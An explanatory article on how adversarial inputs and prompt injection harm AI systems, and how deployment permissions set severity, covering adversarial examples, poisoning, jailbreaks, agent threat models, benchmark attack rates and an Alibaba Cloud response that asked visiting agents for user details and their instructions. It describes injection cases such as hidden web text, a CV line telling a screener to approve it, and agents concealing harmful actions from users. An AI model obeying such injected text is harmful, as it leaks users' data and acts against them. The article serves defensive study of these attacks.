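# Harm from adversarial inputs to AI systems, and how deployment context sets its severity

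## Adversarial inputs and the systems that receive them

An adversarial input is content that someone has designed to make an AI model err or do what they want. It can be a road sign with stickers on it, a sound clip, an email or a web page. The damage it does depends partly on the model and partly on what people have connected the model to.

A web page can contain text that human visitors can't see, such as white letters on a white background, telling any AI that processes the page to do something its user never asked for. If an assistant asked to summarize the page can only write, the immediate result is a bad summary, which may omit a fact or repeat a falsehood and does harm only if the person believes it. If the assistant can also read and send the person's mail, the hidden text can cause it to send a message containing private material before the person has read anything it wrote. *Not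 what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) describes both situations. It reports that instructions invisible to the user could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it ran in a browser sidebar with access to the open page. It also warns that an assistant able to read and send email could spread injected text from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

### What a model does with an input

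Inference is the use of a model after training, when its parameters are fixed. During inference, the model turns one set of numbers into another. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values, combines them with millions of parameters, and produces a score for each possible label. A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A surrounding program or a person, rather than the model itself, acts on the output, for example by sending an email or braking a car.

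An adversarial example is an adversarial input, usually an image or a sound, that makes a model misclassify or overlook something. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who applied it to images altered so slightly that the change was hard to see. Many later papers made small changes part of the definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that the definition should depend on whether an attacker supplied the input on purpose. In one of their examples, a person illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that detects copies. Viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border, so the change can be obvious as long as the fight stays watchable. The broader definition is better for studying harm because attackers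 don't have to make their changes subtle.

Prompt injection is text or other content that a language model wrongly treats as instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, notes that a third party carries out indirect injection and that the user is often the one harmed. The victim can also be someone other than the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. The employer is harmed, although the applicant never interacts directly with the recruiter's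 system.

### What the terms leave out

A classifier can make errors without an adversary, such as missing a sign covered in snow, and a developer can estimate how often this happens by testing it on enough snowy signs. This method doesn't work for inputs designed to mislead the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with deliberate changes on images of handwritten digits. The model still labeled about half the digits correctly when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it labeled none correctly after changes about a sixteenth as large that were chosen to mislead that particular model. A good score on noisy data is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform under attack.

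Poisoning happens while the model is still being trained. In a Microsoft guide to sorting reports of AI security flaws, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone who submits legitimate antivirus software as malware, so that a detector learns to flag it. They contrast this with colored light on a stop sign, which causes a self-driving car's finished model to miss the sign. An adversarial input leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas poisoning alters them, so every system that runs the model has the flaw.

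Jailbreaking is harder to separate from prompt injection, and people in the field draw the line in different places. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden, typically for themselves. Willison (2024), a software developer, distinguished the two by how the system is built. Maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his wording, in which prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's position and purpose instead, and some attacks fit both descriptions, since a user may inject instructions in order to jailbreak. For questions of harm, the useful difference is who gets hurt. A jailbreaker wants the output, whereas an indirect injection harms a user who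 wanted something else, such as a summary.

### Why small changes mislead image models

Attacks on classifiers are older than the vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work in 1988 and to demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. What Szegedy and colleagues added in 2013, at about the same time as a separate group under Battista Biggio, was a general way to find such inputs by optimization, and the discovery that the best image models of the day were wide open to it. The standard statement of the problem now follows Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

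$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. δ is the attacker's change, and S is the set of allowed changes, which in this version are those that move no pixel by more than ε. The attacker searches S for the change that makes the model most wrong. Ordinary training instead holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss.

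Mądry and colleagues trained networks to keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change to each input. On simple handwritten digits, their best network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On small color photographs, accuracy was only 46%, though this was a large improvement on earlier work.

Two features of the formula limit its use for assessing harm. The bound ε is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", a condition the boxing pirate example doesn't depend on. The loss also doesn't measure consequences, so a wrong dog breed and a missed stop sign can have the same loss.

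*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes a simple arithmetic explanation for why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of values, even though each shift stays tiny. With 150,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 (about the smallest step in an ordinary digital image), each value contributes 0.00007 and the total rises by 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically change the total by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough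 for the same thing to happen.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs mainly because they behave too linearly, and its experiments fit that argument. One network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits it was given, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A safeguard that steps in only when the model is unsure would have missed most of these errors.

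The linear account has been challenged. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests it directly.

The test found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's function bends more in the attacker's direction than in a random one. This contradicts the assumption behind the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of possible images, but *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites later evidence that they fill dense regions. A third proposal is that models rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not perceive and small changes can erase. The cause remains in dispute, but models are vulnerable whichever account is right.

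An adversarial input made for one model can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues tested images made to fool one digit classifier on other classifiers and saw error rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. An attacker may therefore succeed without a copy of the target model, but success isn't guaranteed.

### Why language models follow text they were only meant to read

When a developer builds a product on a language model, a program joins the developer's instructions to the user's input and any pages or files the task requires. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, so it can mistake text it was meant to process for instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gave this weakness its common name in September of that year, though the phrase had appeared in a tweet in May. It built on a demonstration by Riley Goodside, in which a model asked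 to translate a sentence instead followed a command inside it.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in database software. A program with this flaw pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who knows the command language can make the database run that text. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture they had then. In 2025, David C similarly argued that the flaw may never have a complete fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories for data and instructions.

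Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some sources more authority than others. A model should use text from a web page to inform its answer but never follow it as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models preserve these distinctions internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed. When text read like a user's request but was tagged as tool output, the probe for one model assigned an 88% probability to user text and 9% to tool output.

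Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose with the probe's measure of confusion about the source, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. In a related attack, they rephrased the injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of the source it imitated, and success fell from 61% to 10%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may separate sources better. Still, the result explains why a developer's tag is a poor security boundary on its own, since the attacker still controls how the text sounds.

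### From output to effect

A model's deployment context is the users, data, permissions, tools, machinery, checks and safeguards around it that determine what its outputs do. The outputs of an output-only system take effect only when a person or a separate process uses them, while an acting system carries out its outputs itself, through software tools or physical machinery. Many acting systems are agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and call tools along the way. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that sends an email, runs code or queries a database.

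When a mail agent opens the web page with the hidden line, its program places the page's text in the model's input, after the developer's instructions and the user's request. If the attack works, the model's output includes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of the mail function, an address and a message. A second program detects the call and may compare the address with an approved list or ask the user to confirm. If it does neither, the mail goes out. The summarizer has no program that looks for tool calls, so the same output would only put odd text on the screen. Once the model has produced the text, whether the error causes harm depends on who or what acts on it.

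The distinction applies to whole systems, so the same model can be part of either kind. A CV-scoring model is part of an output-only system while a recruiter reads the scores. Once the company lets software reject everyone below a threshold, the same score can end an application. Smaller details of the deployment also matter. Gilmer and colleagues considered a sound recording that contains a disguised command to a home voice assistant, perhaps to unlock a security system. They noted that the disguise matters only if someone is in the room to hear the recording and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud.

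David C's rule for systems with tools is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. This helps a designer estimate the maximum damage, but not how often attacks cause it. Researchers measure frequency with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a goal the experimenter defined, which may fall short of real harm. In one test by Ye and colleagues, an agent with access to a command line and a local file of secrets had to summarize a web page, and an attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. The rate could have been lower for the same runs if the experimenter had counted only thefts of passwords that still worked.

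## Who the attacker is and what they control

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can alter. Engineers need one because every test has to assume particular attackers. When a recruiter uses a model to screen CVs, the potential attackers are job applicants, who each control one document and want an interview. If a company uses the same model in a mail agent, anyone who has the address can send it text, and some of them will want the contents of the mailbox. A test designed around applicants would not cover most of these senders.

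### The rules of the game

Gilmer and colleagues treated an attack on a classifier as a game between attacker and defender, whose rules include the attacker's goal. The attacker may need one particular error (a targeted attack), as when an intruder has to pass for a specific employee, or any error may do (an untargeted attack). The researchers added that if the attacker can get what they want without making the model err, adversarial examples may be the wrong thing to study for that system.

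An attacker's knowledge can range from a full copy of the model and its training data (the white-box setting) to only the answers the model returns (the black-box setting). A defender can limit how many of those answers an attacker gets. For example, if a social media site bans an account the first time it uploads a forbidden picture, the account's owner has little chance to learn by trial and error how to get one past the site's filter.

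Who moves first also matters. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model on them. The defender faces a much harder test if it has to commit first, because the attacker can then study the finished model and design inputs for it. Papers that didn't state the order caused confusion. Several of them proposed detectors for adversarial examples, and the security researchers Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these with attacks that took the detectors into account. Gilmer and colleagues thought clearer rules might have prevented this cycle.

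Some attackers and defenders also face each other repeatedly. The maker of a spam filter can learn from earlier mail before the next batch arrives, so a filter that a determined spammer can beat may still be worth running.

### Five grades of permitted input

What the attacker may submit is the remaining rule, and Gilmer and colleagues sorted the possibilities into five grades.

| Grade | What the attacker may submit | Case |
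|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person could tell it from the original | No convincing case |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view match past a copy detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a real input | Playing a disguised command to a voice assistant while its owner listens |
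| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Which grade applies often depends on who sees or hears the input. The pirate's viewers want the attack to succeed. When someone posts intimate photographs to harass the person in them, most viewers are neutral, but the harassment fails unless the victim stays recognizable. The voice assistant case becomes unconstrained when nobody is home to hear the command.

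When a camera checks for banned people, the attacks that will work also depend on whether guards patrol the entrance. If they do, an intruder needs a disguise that looks like an ordinary uncovered face. Otherwise, the intruder can wear anything that stops the camera from recognizing them. The software is the same in both cases, so testing it alone can't establish which attacks it will encounter.

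Attackers also differ in what they start with. The pirate has to start with footage of the match, whereas a spammer can create a picture from nothing, as long as people can read the advertisement. The spammer's picture can't be described as a small change because there is no original to compare it with.

### Whether small changes matter for security

Research on defenses had concentrated on the most restricted attacker. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used some version of the rules behind the formula with ε, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only by a small measured amount. They looked for a real product in which an attacker would have to obey those rules and found none. An attacker might prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if that fails, the attacker can still make an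 obvious change, which a defense against only subtle changes would not stop.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that such a defense can give little protection against changes it wasn't designed to resist. Mądry and colleagues had trained a digit classifier that withstood many attempts to break it with small changes. When Gilmer's team altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked. It required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries.

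The measured size of a change to a picture is a poor guide to whether people will notice it. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but for most pictures it measures as a large change. Many of the defenses also increased the model's errors on ordinary inputs, so an attacker who submits unaltered pictures and waits for a mistake would succeed more often against those models than against undefended ones.

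Defense papers most often used the example of a stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular intersection could subtly alter the sign, but designing the alteration takes expertise, and it may fail against the model in the actual car, in different light, or from another angle. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, since it leaves no sign to detect. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to make cars handle a missing sign safely even if no one attacks it. This makes it hard to justify a sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

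Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagreed. He and his colleagues had introduced the small-change rules in 2014 as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. They mostly haven't, but he argued that research on small changes is still useful basic research because it exposes shortcomings in neural networks and may help with security later. This argument doesn't support the claim that the research makes any particular product safer.

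Goodfellow also disputed how to weigh errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack. In his view the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, repeat it and use it against other models. A developer should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by c and raises accuracy under attack by a, and that a share p of inputs comes from attackers. The defense improves overall accuracy when

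$$p\,a > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{a+c}.$$

In the comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced, one defended image model was more accurate overall than the undefended model only when attackers supplied at least 7.1% of inputs. That threshold means the defense gains about thirteen points of accuracy on attacked inputs for every point it loses on other inputs. Such a defense could be worth using in a spam filter but not in software that sorts holiday photographs. The calculation counts every error equally, so applying it to a car would require weighting errors by their consequences.

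The stop sign argument also assumes that the attacker is at the intersection and doesn't mind being noticed. A fallen sign is obvious to every passer-by, and somebody will probably report it. An altered sign that people still read as a stop sign could stay up for months and mislead only machines, though driving experiments are needed to show how real cars respond. Whoever altered it could also pass the stickers off as ordinary vandalism. Stealth and deniability make attacks on the model more attractive than the stop sign argument suggests, but they don't justify the small-change rules. The attacker needs an input that arouses no suspicion, and stickers that look like graffiti are enough for that, even though anyone could tell the altered sign from the original.

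The attacker's distance from the target matters more. Someone in another country can't knock over a road sign, but they can publish a web page that an agent will read. To send mail from a stranger's account, they would normally have to steal a password first, so getting the stranger's agent to send it may be the easiest way. One page can also reach many victims. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, treats persistence as the core of the threat, because an attacker plants the text once and later agents keep encountering it. The argument that attackers have easier options than fooling a model is therefore convincing for road signs but much weaker for agents.

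### Trusted and untrusted channels

Research on agents has largely settled on one threat model, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. In this threat model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and what the user types are trusted. Everything else the agent reads is untrusted, including web pages, emails, files, tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's own saved memory. The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defenses work, and can keep revising the attack, but can't change the model's parameters or the software that enforces its permissions.

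It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defenses, because the defender moves first and the attacker can adapt. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve published defenses, most of which had nearly perfect scores on fixed sets of attacks. When other researchers designed attacks around these defenses, they beat most of them over 90% of the time.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an indirect attacker needs only a way to place content somewhere the agent will look. Often no person reads that content first, so the attacker can write almost anything. The attack instead has to stay hidden in the agent's reply, which the user does read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition where, in most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent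 took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply with no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent mail.

Even a trusted user may paste in text from a stranger, and the system will then treat the stranger's words as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues credit this objection to Willison, and it applies to any defense that sorts text by where it entered the system.

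Group chats raise a similar problem. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) connected an agent called OpenClaw to test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, where any member of a group could address it. They classed messages from unverified members as untrusted, but noted that the software running an agent may pass such messages to the model in a role that carries instructions. Injection through group chats succeeded with every model they tested. Adding an agent to a group can therefore lead the model to treat every member as a user, even though the owner meant to be the only one giving it instructions.

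An agent also can't ignore untrusted channels, because most of its work is reading them. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, proposed a finer distinction, based on whether a source has authority over the decision it tries to influence. In their example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over damaged goods and to take the refund from the marketplace's order record, which authorizes $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the figure at $1,074.99. That evidence is an injection even if nothing in it looks like a command, because the buyer has no authority to set the refund.

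Suppose instead that the user asks only what reason the buyer gave. The buyer is the proper source for that, so a false story about damage is then misinformation, and the agent would need independent evidence to detect it. This test is more precise than a list of trusted channels, but it requires someone to specify who may decide what. Zhang and colleagues wrote this into each user's request, but real users seldom do, so an agent would have to infer it from context.

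### What researchers let the attacker know

Studies published in 2026 share most of this threat model and still give their attackers very different advantages.

Dziemian and colleagues were among the most generous to attackers. Their contestants controlled part of one email, file or web page. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause. They could also see which tools the agent had already used, though not the tools' full definitions. The organizers describe this as "more permissive than typical real-world conditions", where an attacker would first have to discover details such as tool names. They present their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The bound doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several turns, because the rules allowed only one.

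Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also assumed that the attacker fully knows the system's design, following an old cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure when only its key is secret. They then separately varied two other kinds of knowledge: whether the attacker has the model's parameters or can only query it, and whether the attacker knows the user's exact task. Knowing the task helped little. Attacks prepared for a range of tasks did at least as well as attacks prepared for one. Developing attacks on the real target seemed to matter more, since those developed on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. That comparison involved only three models, all from 2025, but it suggests that keeping users' tasks private is a weak safeguard.

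Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or buyer, and can write only where that role normally writes. The attacker knows the public layout of the system and the kinds of decision their document might feed into, but doesn't know what the user will ask and can't see internal records or the agent's reasoning. The experimenters helped the attacker by pairing each attack with a task that was sure to reach the targeted decision, and they say their results are conditional on this pairing. Outside the experiment, a vendor's planted text might sit in a file for months before an agent used it for anything relevant.

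Attackers also differ in their access to the channel. *AgentCanary* separates an attacker who can add text to somebody else's legitimate page from one who controls the whole page, which is roughly the difference between posting a comment and owning the website. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan used only places that an arbitrary malicious person could reasonably reach and that accepted text of any length. Many real comment boxes and form fields limit the length. Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Anthropic's Claude models, so the report warns against using the results to compare different models. A model may look safer simply because the attacker was not trained against it.

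Some of these assumptions raise the measured attack success rate and others lower it, so two studies can report very different rates for equally secure agents. Before using a published rate, a developer should check whether the attacker in the study could do what the developer's own vendors, customers or correspondents can do.

### Who supplies the input, who runs the system and who is hurt

Describing only an attacker and a victim leaves out the operator, who chooses the system's permissions and safeguards. In the refund example, a buyer supplies the false figure, a marketplace runs the agent, and the seller may bear the loss. In the intersection example, a vandal alters the sign, a company supplies the driving software, and the person hurt may be a pedestrian who never chose to deal with either. When the operator doesn't bear the loss, it has less reason to pay for safeguards, and the people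 who do bear it usually can't change the system. A threat model based only on the operator's interests may omit those people.

Adversarial inputs can come from large companies as well as from criminals and cheats. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case in which a large cloud provider supplied the input and said it was defending its service. A developer in China had been using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour when many of his requests began to fail. Some returned a long English message asking an AI agent to send the computer's login name and public internet address, the email address attached to the developer's code, and the location of his project. The message also asked for the agent's task, operating instructions and permitted tools. The developer supplied none of this, and there is no evidence that any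 agent did. The company hasn't said whether it received any data.

In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said in a statement that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered a risk-control policy. It said it intended the message to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of misuse, and to stop delivering them as prompts.

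The explanation doesn't show why a single request carrying the tool's identifier also received the message, though the earlier hour of heavy use might be the reason. The developer found that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and that a different program received the same message when it sent the tool's exact identifier. These checks suggest that the message came from the company's servers, which fits the company's account. But they come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behavior.

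The company's threat model is about visiting agents that may be abusing its service, while the developer's is about dangerous text coming back from the service. Both concerns can be reasonable, so the company's motive doesn't settle whether the message was an injection. The authority test that Zhang and colleagues proposed is more useful. A cloud provider may decide whether to answer a request, so it could have refused this one or asked the account holder to verify their identity. It has no authority to decide what leaves a customer's computer, so by that test the message was an injection, even if the company's explanation is entirely true.

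The company also had a milder way to recognize some agents. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *AI Mode* describes a setting that labels each request as coming from an AI agent, so that its services can tell agents from people. The label wouldn't have replaced a real check for abuse, because users have to switch the setting on and anyone abusing the service could leave it off. Still, having this option weakens the case for asking a customer's agent about its instructions and tools.

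The information that Dziemian and colleagues gave their contestants included the agents' instructions and tool names, which real attackers would normally have to find out for themselves. If an agent had answered the message and the data had later leaked, somebody else would have had much of the groundwork for an attack.

The standard threat model treats the results of all tool calls as untrusted, including those from a supplier the user has good reason to trust, so it covers the case without anyone having to judge Alibaba Cloud's honesty. The certificate established where the message came from but couldn't establish that an agent should follow its instructions.

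## How a model's mistake becomes harm

The message from Alibaba Cloud's servers was a request for private details, but there is no evidence that any agent supplied them. An adversarial input can fail at several points before it harms anyone. Tracing an attack through these points can show how much of the damage comes from the model and how much from the system around it.

### Five stages

An adversarial input causes harm only if it reaches the model, the model errs, the system acts on the error, and the action does damage. People or software may still catch and reverse the damage in time.

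Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction for a mail agent to forward a contract to a stranger. The agent may never open the page, the model may ignore the instruction, or the mail program may reject the address. Even if the mail goes out, the owner loses nothing if the contract is already public. If it is confidential, the owner can't take it back once the stranger has read it. If the instruction were instead to delete a calendar entry, the owner could probably restore it in a minute.

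Research on self-driving cars similarly distinguishes a model's error from its effect. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines a system-level failure as behavior that departs from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. It cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which some attacks fooled the model without making the vehicle fail, largely because they didn't account for physical facts such as the car's braking and steering limits and the position of its sensors. Even a system-level failure may do no damage, as when a car runs a stop sign at an empty intersection.

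Experimenters also have to decide what counts as damage. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, uses a language model to judge whether the result an attacker wants would be harmful. The result must cause a concrete and more than trivial loss, such as stolen money, deleted data, exposed secrets, weakened security, falsified information used in a decision, or a service that people can no longer use. Differing from what the user asked for isn't enough. This is a stricter test than asking whether the model obeyed the attacker. But the judge rates the result the attacker is aiming for, so it can't consider whether someone would have noticed and undone it.

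### Likelihood, severity and blast radius

Likelihood is the chance that an attack gets through the stages. If each q below is the chance of passing one stage after passing all the earlier ones, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = q_{\text{reach}} \times q_{\text{err}} \times q_{\text{act}} \times q_{\text{damage}} \times q_{\text{unreversed}}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the mail agent opens the hostile page half the time, the model obeys the hidden line 2% of the time, and the mail program carries out 80% of the resulting calls. Half of the sent messages contain something confidential, and in half of those cases nobody can contain the leak. The chance of lasting harm is then 0.2%. A laboratory test that always shows the agent the page and counts every sent message as a success would correctly report an attack success rate of 1.6%, eight times the chance of lasting harm.

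Multiplying these chances is only valid if each one describes the attacks that passed the earlier stages. An attacker who knows that the mail program blocks unfamiliar addresses will try a familiar one, so a block rate measured on careless attacks would overstate the protection.

Severity is how bad the consequences are if an attack succeeds. It depends mostly on what the system does with the error and on how much of the damage people can reverse. Risk combines likelihood and severity. Its simplest measure is expected loss, the average loss from a successful attack multiplied by the expected number of successes. However, expected loss doesn't show how large the worst losses could be. A certain loss of $500,000 and a 1% chance of losing $50 million have the same expected value, but the larger loss could bankrupt a company that would survive the smaller one.

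An attack's blast radius is the set of people, data and equipment it can affect if it succeeds. Severity often grows with blast radius, but not always. An attack that makes an agent reveal the lunch orders of 50,000 employees does little harm, while one that makes a car hit a single pedestrian may kill someone.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p and all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

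$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, a 63% chance in a hundred, and a 99.996% chance in a thousand. This helps explain why Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defense against prompt injection is good enough if it works 99% of the time. He points out that the standard fix for SQL injection works every time when programmers apply it correctly, and that no digital activity relying on SQL databases would be safe if the fix worked only 99% of the time.

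The formula assumes that an attacker can keep trying without consequence, which may not be true. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can give a defender early warning. The defender may then lock out an attacker after twenty attempts when the attack needs a thousand.

Attempts are also seldom independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five malicious tasks. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average, and allowing 25 attempts raised the average to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

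Newer models show the same gap. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test with 40 coding scenarios and 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but did so in only 13.

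The likely reason is that some targets are much easier to break than others. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt succeeds against one target in a hundred and no attempt succeeds against the rest. A thousand attempts on a randomly chosen target would then have a 1% chance of breaking it, whereas the formula gives nearly 100%. When the average covers both easy and hard targets, the formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts will break a randomly chosen one.

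An attacker who studies each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so extrapolating from the first attempt would understate the danger. Measuring success over a realistic number of attempts gives a better estimate.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an organization's agents encounter hostile text 10,000 times in a year, and each encounter independently has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent. The organization should expect about 100 hijacks.

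If the agents can only write summaries, each hijack produces a misleading summary that wastes a minute of somebody's time, at a cost of $1. With 100 hijacks a year, the annual loss is $100. If the agents can send email from employees' accounts, each hijack leaks private messages at an average cost of $5,000, and the annual loss is $500,000. The model makes the same number of mistakes in both cases. A check that stops 90% of the harmful messages cuts the loss from email to $50,000 without changing the model.

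If the agents can instead delete a database that the whole organization shares, one successful hijack is enough to destroy it, so losses no longer add up from one hijack to the next. The table compares these deployments with the effect of using a better model that would reduce the hijack rate to 0.1%.

| Deployment | Hijack rate of 1% | Hijack rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | $100 expected loss | $10 expected loss |
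| Mailbox access | $500,000 expected loss | $50,000 expected loss |
| Mailbox access with a 90% check | $50,000 expected loss | $5,000 expected loss |
| Power to delete one shared database | Near-certain loss of the database | 99.995% chance of losing the database |

The better model reduces the first three losses tenfold but barely reduces the risk of losing the database. Combining the model with a check that stops 90% of deletions would still leave a 63% chance of losing the data. Getting that chance below 1% through the model alone would require a hijack rate of about one in a million. Removing the agents' permission to delete the database would stop hijacked agents from deleting it, whatever the hijack rate. A backup that the agents can't reach wouldn't prevent the deletion, but it would let the organization restore the data.

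These results depend on the exposures being independent. Suppose instead that all 10,000 pages carry the same text and identical agents respond to it in the same way, so it hijacks either all of them or none. If the text has a 1% chance of working, the expected number of hijacks is still 100. The chance of losing the database falls to 1%, but there is now a 1% chance that the mailbox agents without the check cause a $50 million loss. Real deployments fall between these cases because many agents share a model but have different tasks and instructions.

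### The argument that deployment sets severity

Attackers will sometimes fool a model that reads untrusted content, but a hijacked system can do only what its abilities and permissions allow. Limiting these therefore limits the harm.

David C reaches much the same conclusion by treating a language model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

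There is good evidence that attackers can fool current models. Dziemian (2026) reported that none of the 13 models in Gray Swan's public competition was immune. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, offer a reason to expect this to continue. Suppose an agent receives an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the statement is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false. A fixed rule for such statements will either block genuine refunds by rejecting them all or let attacks through by accepting them.

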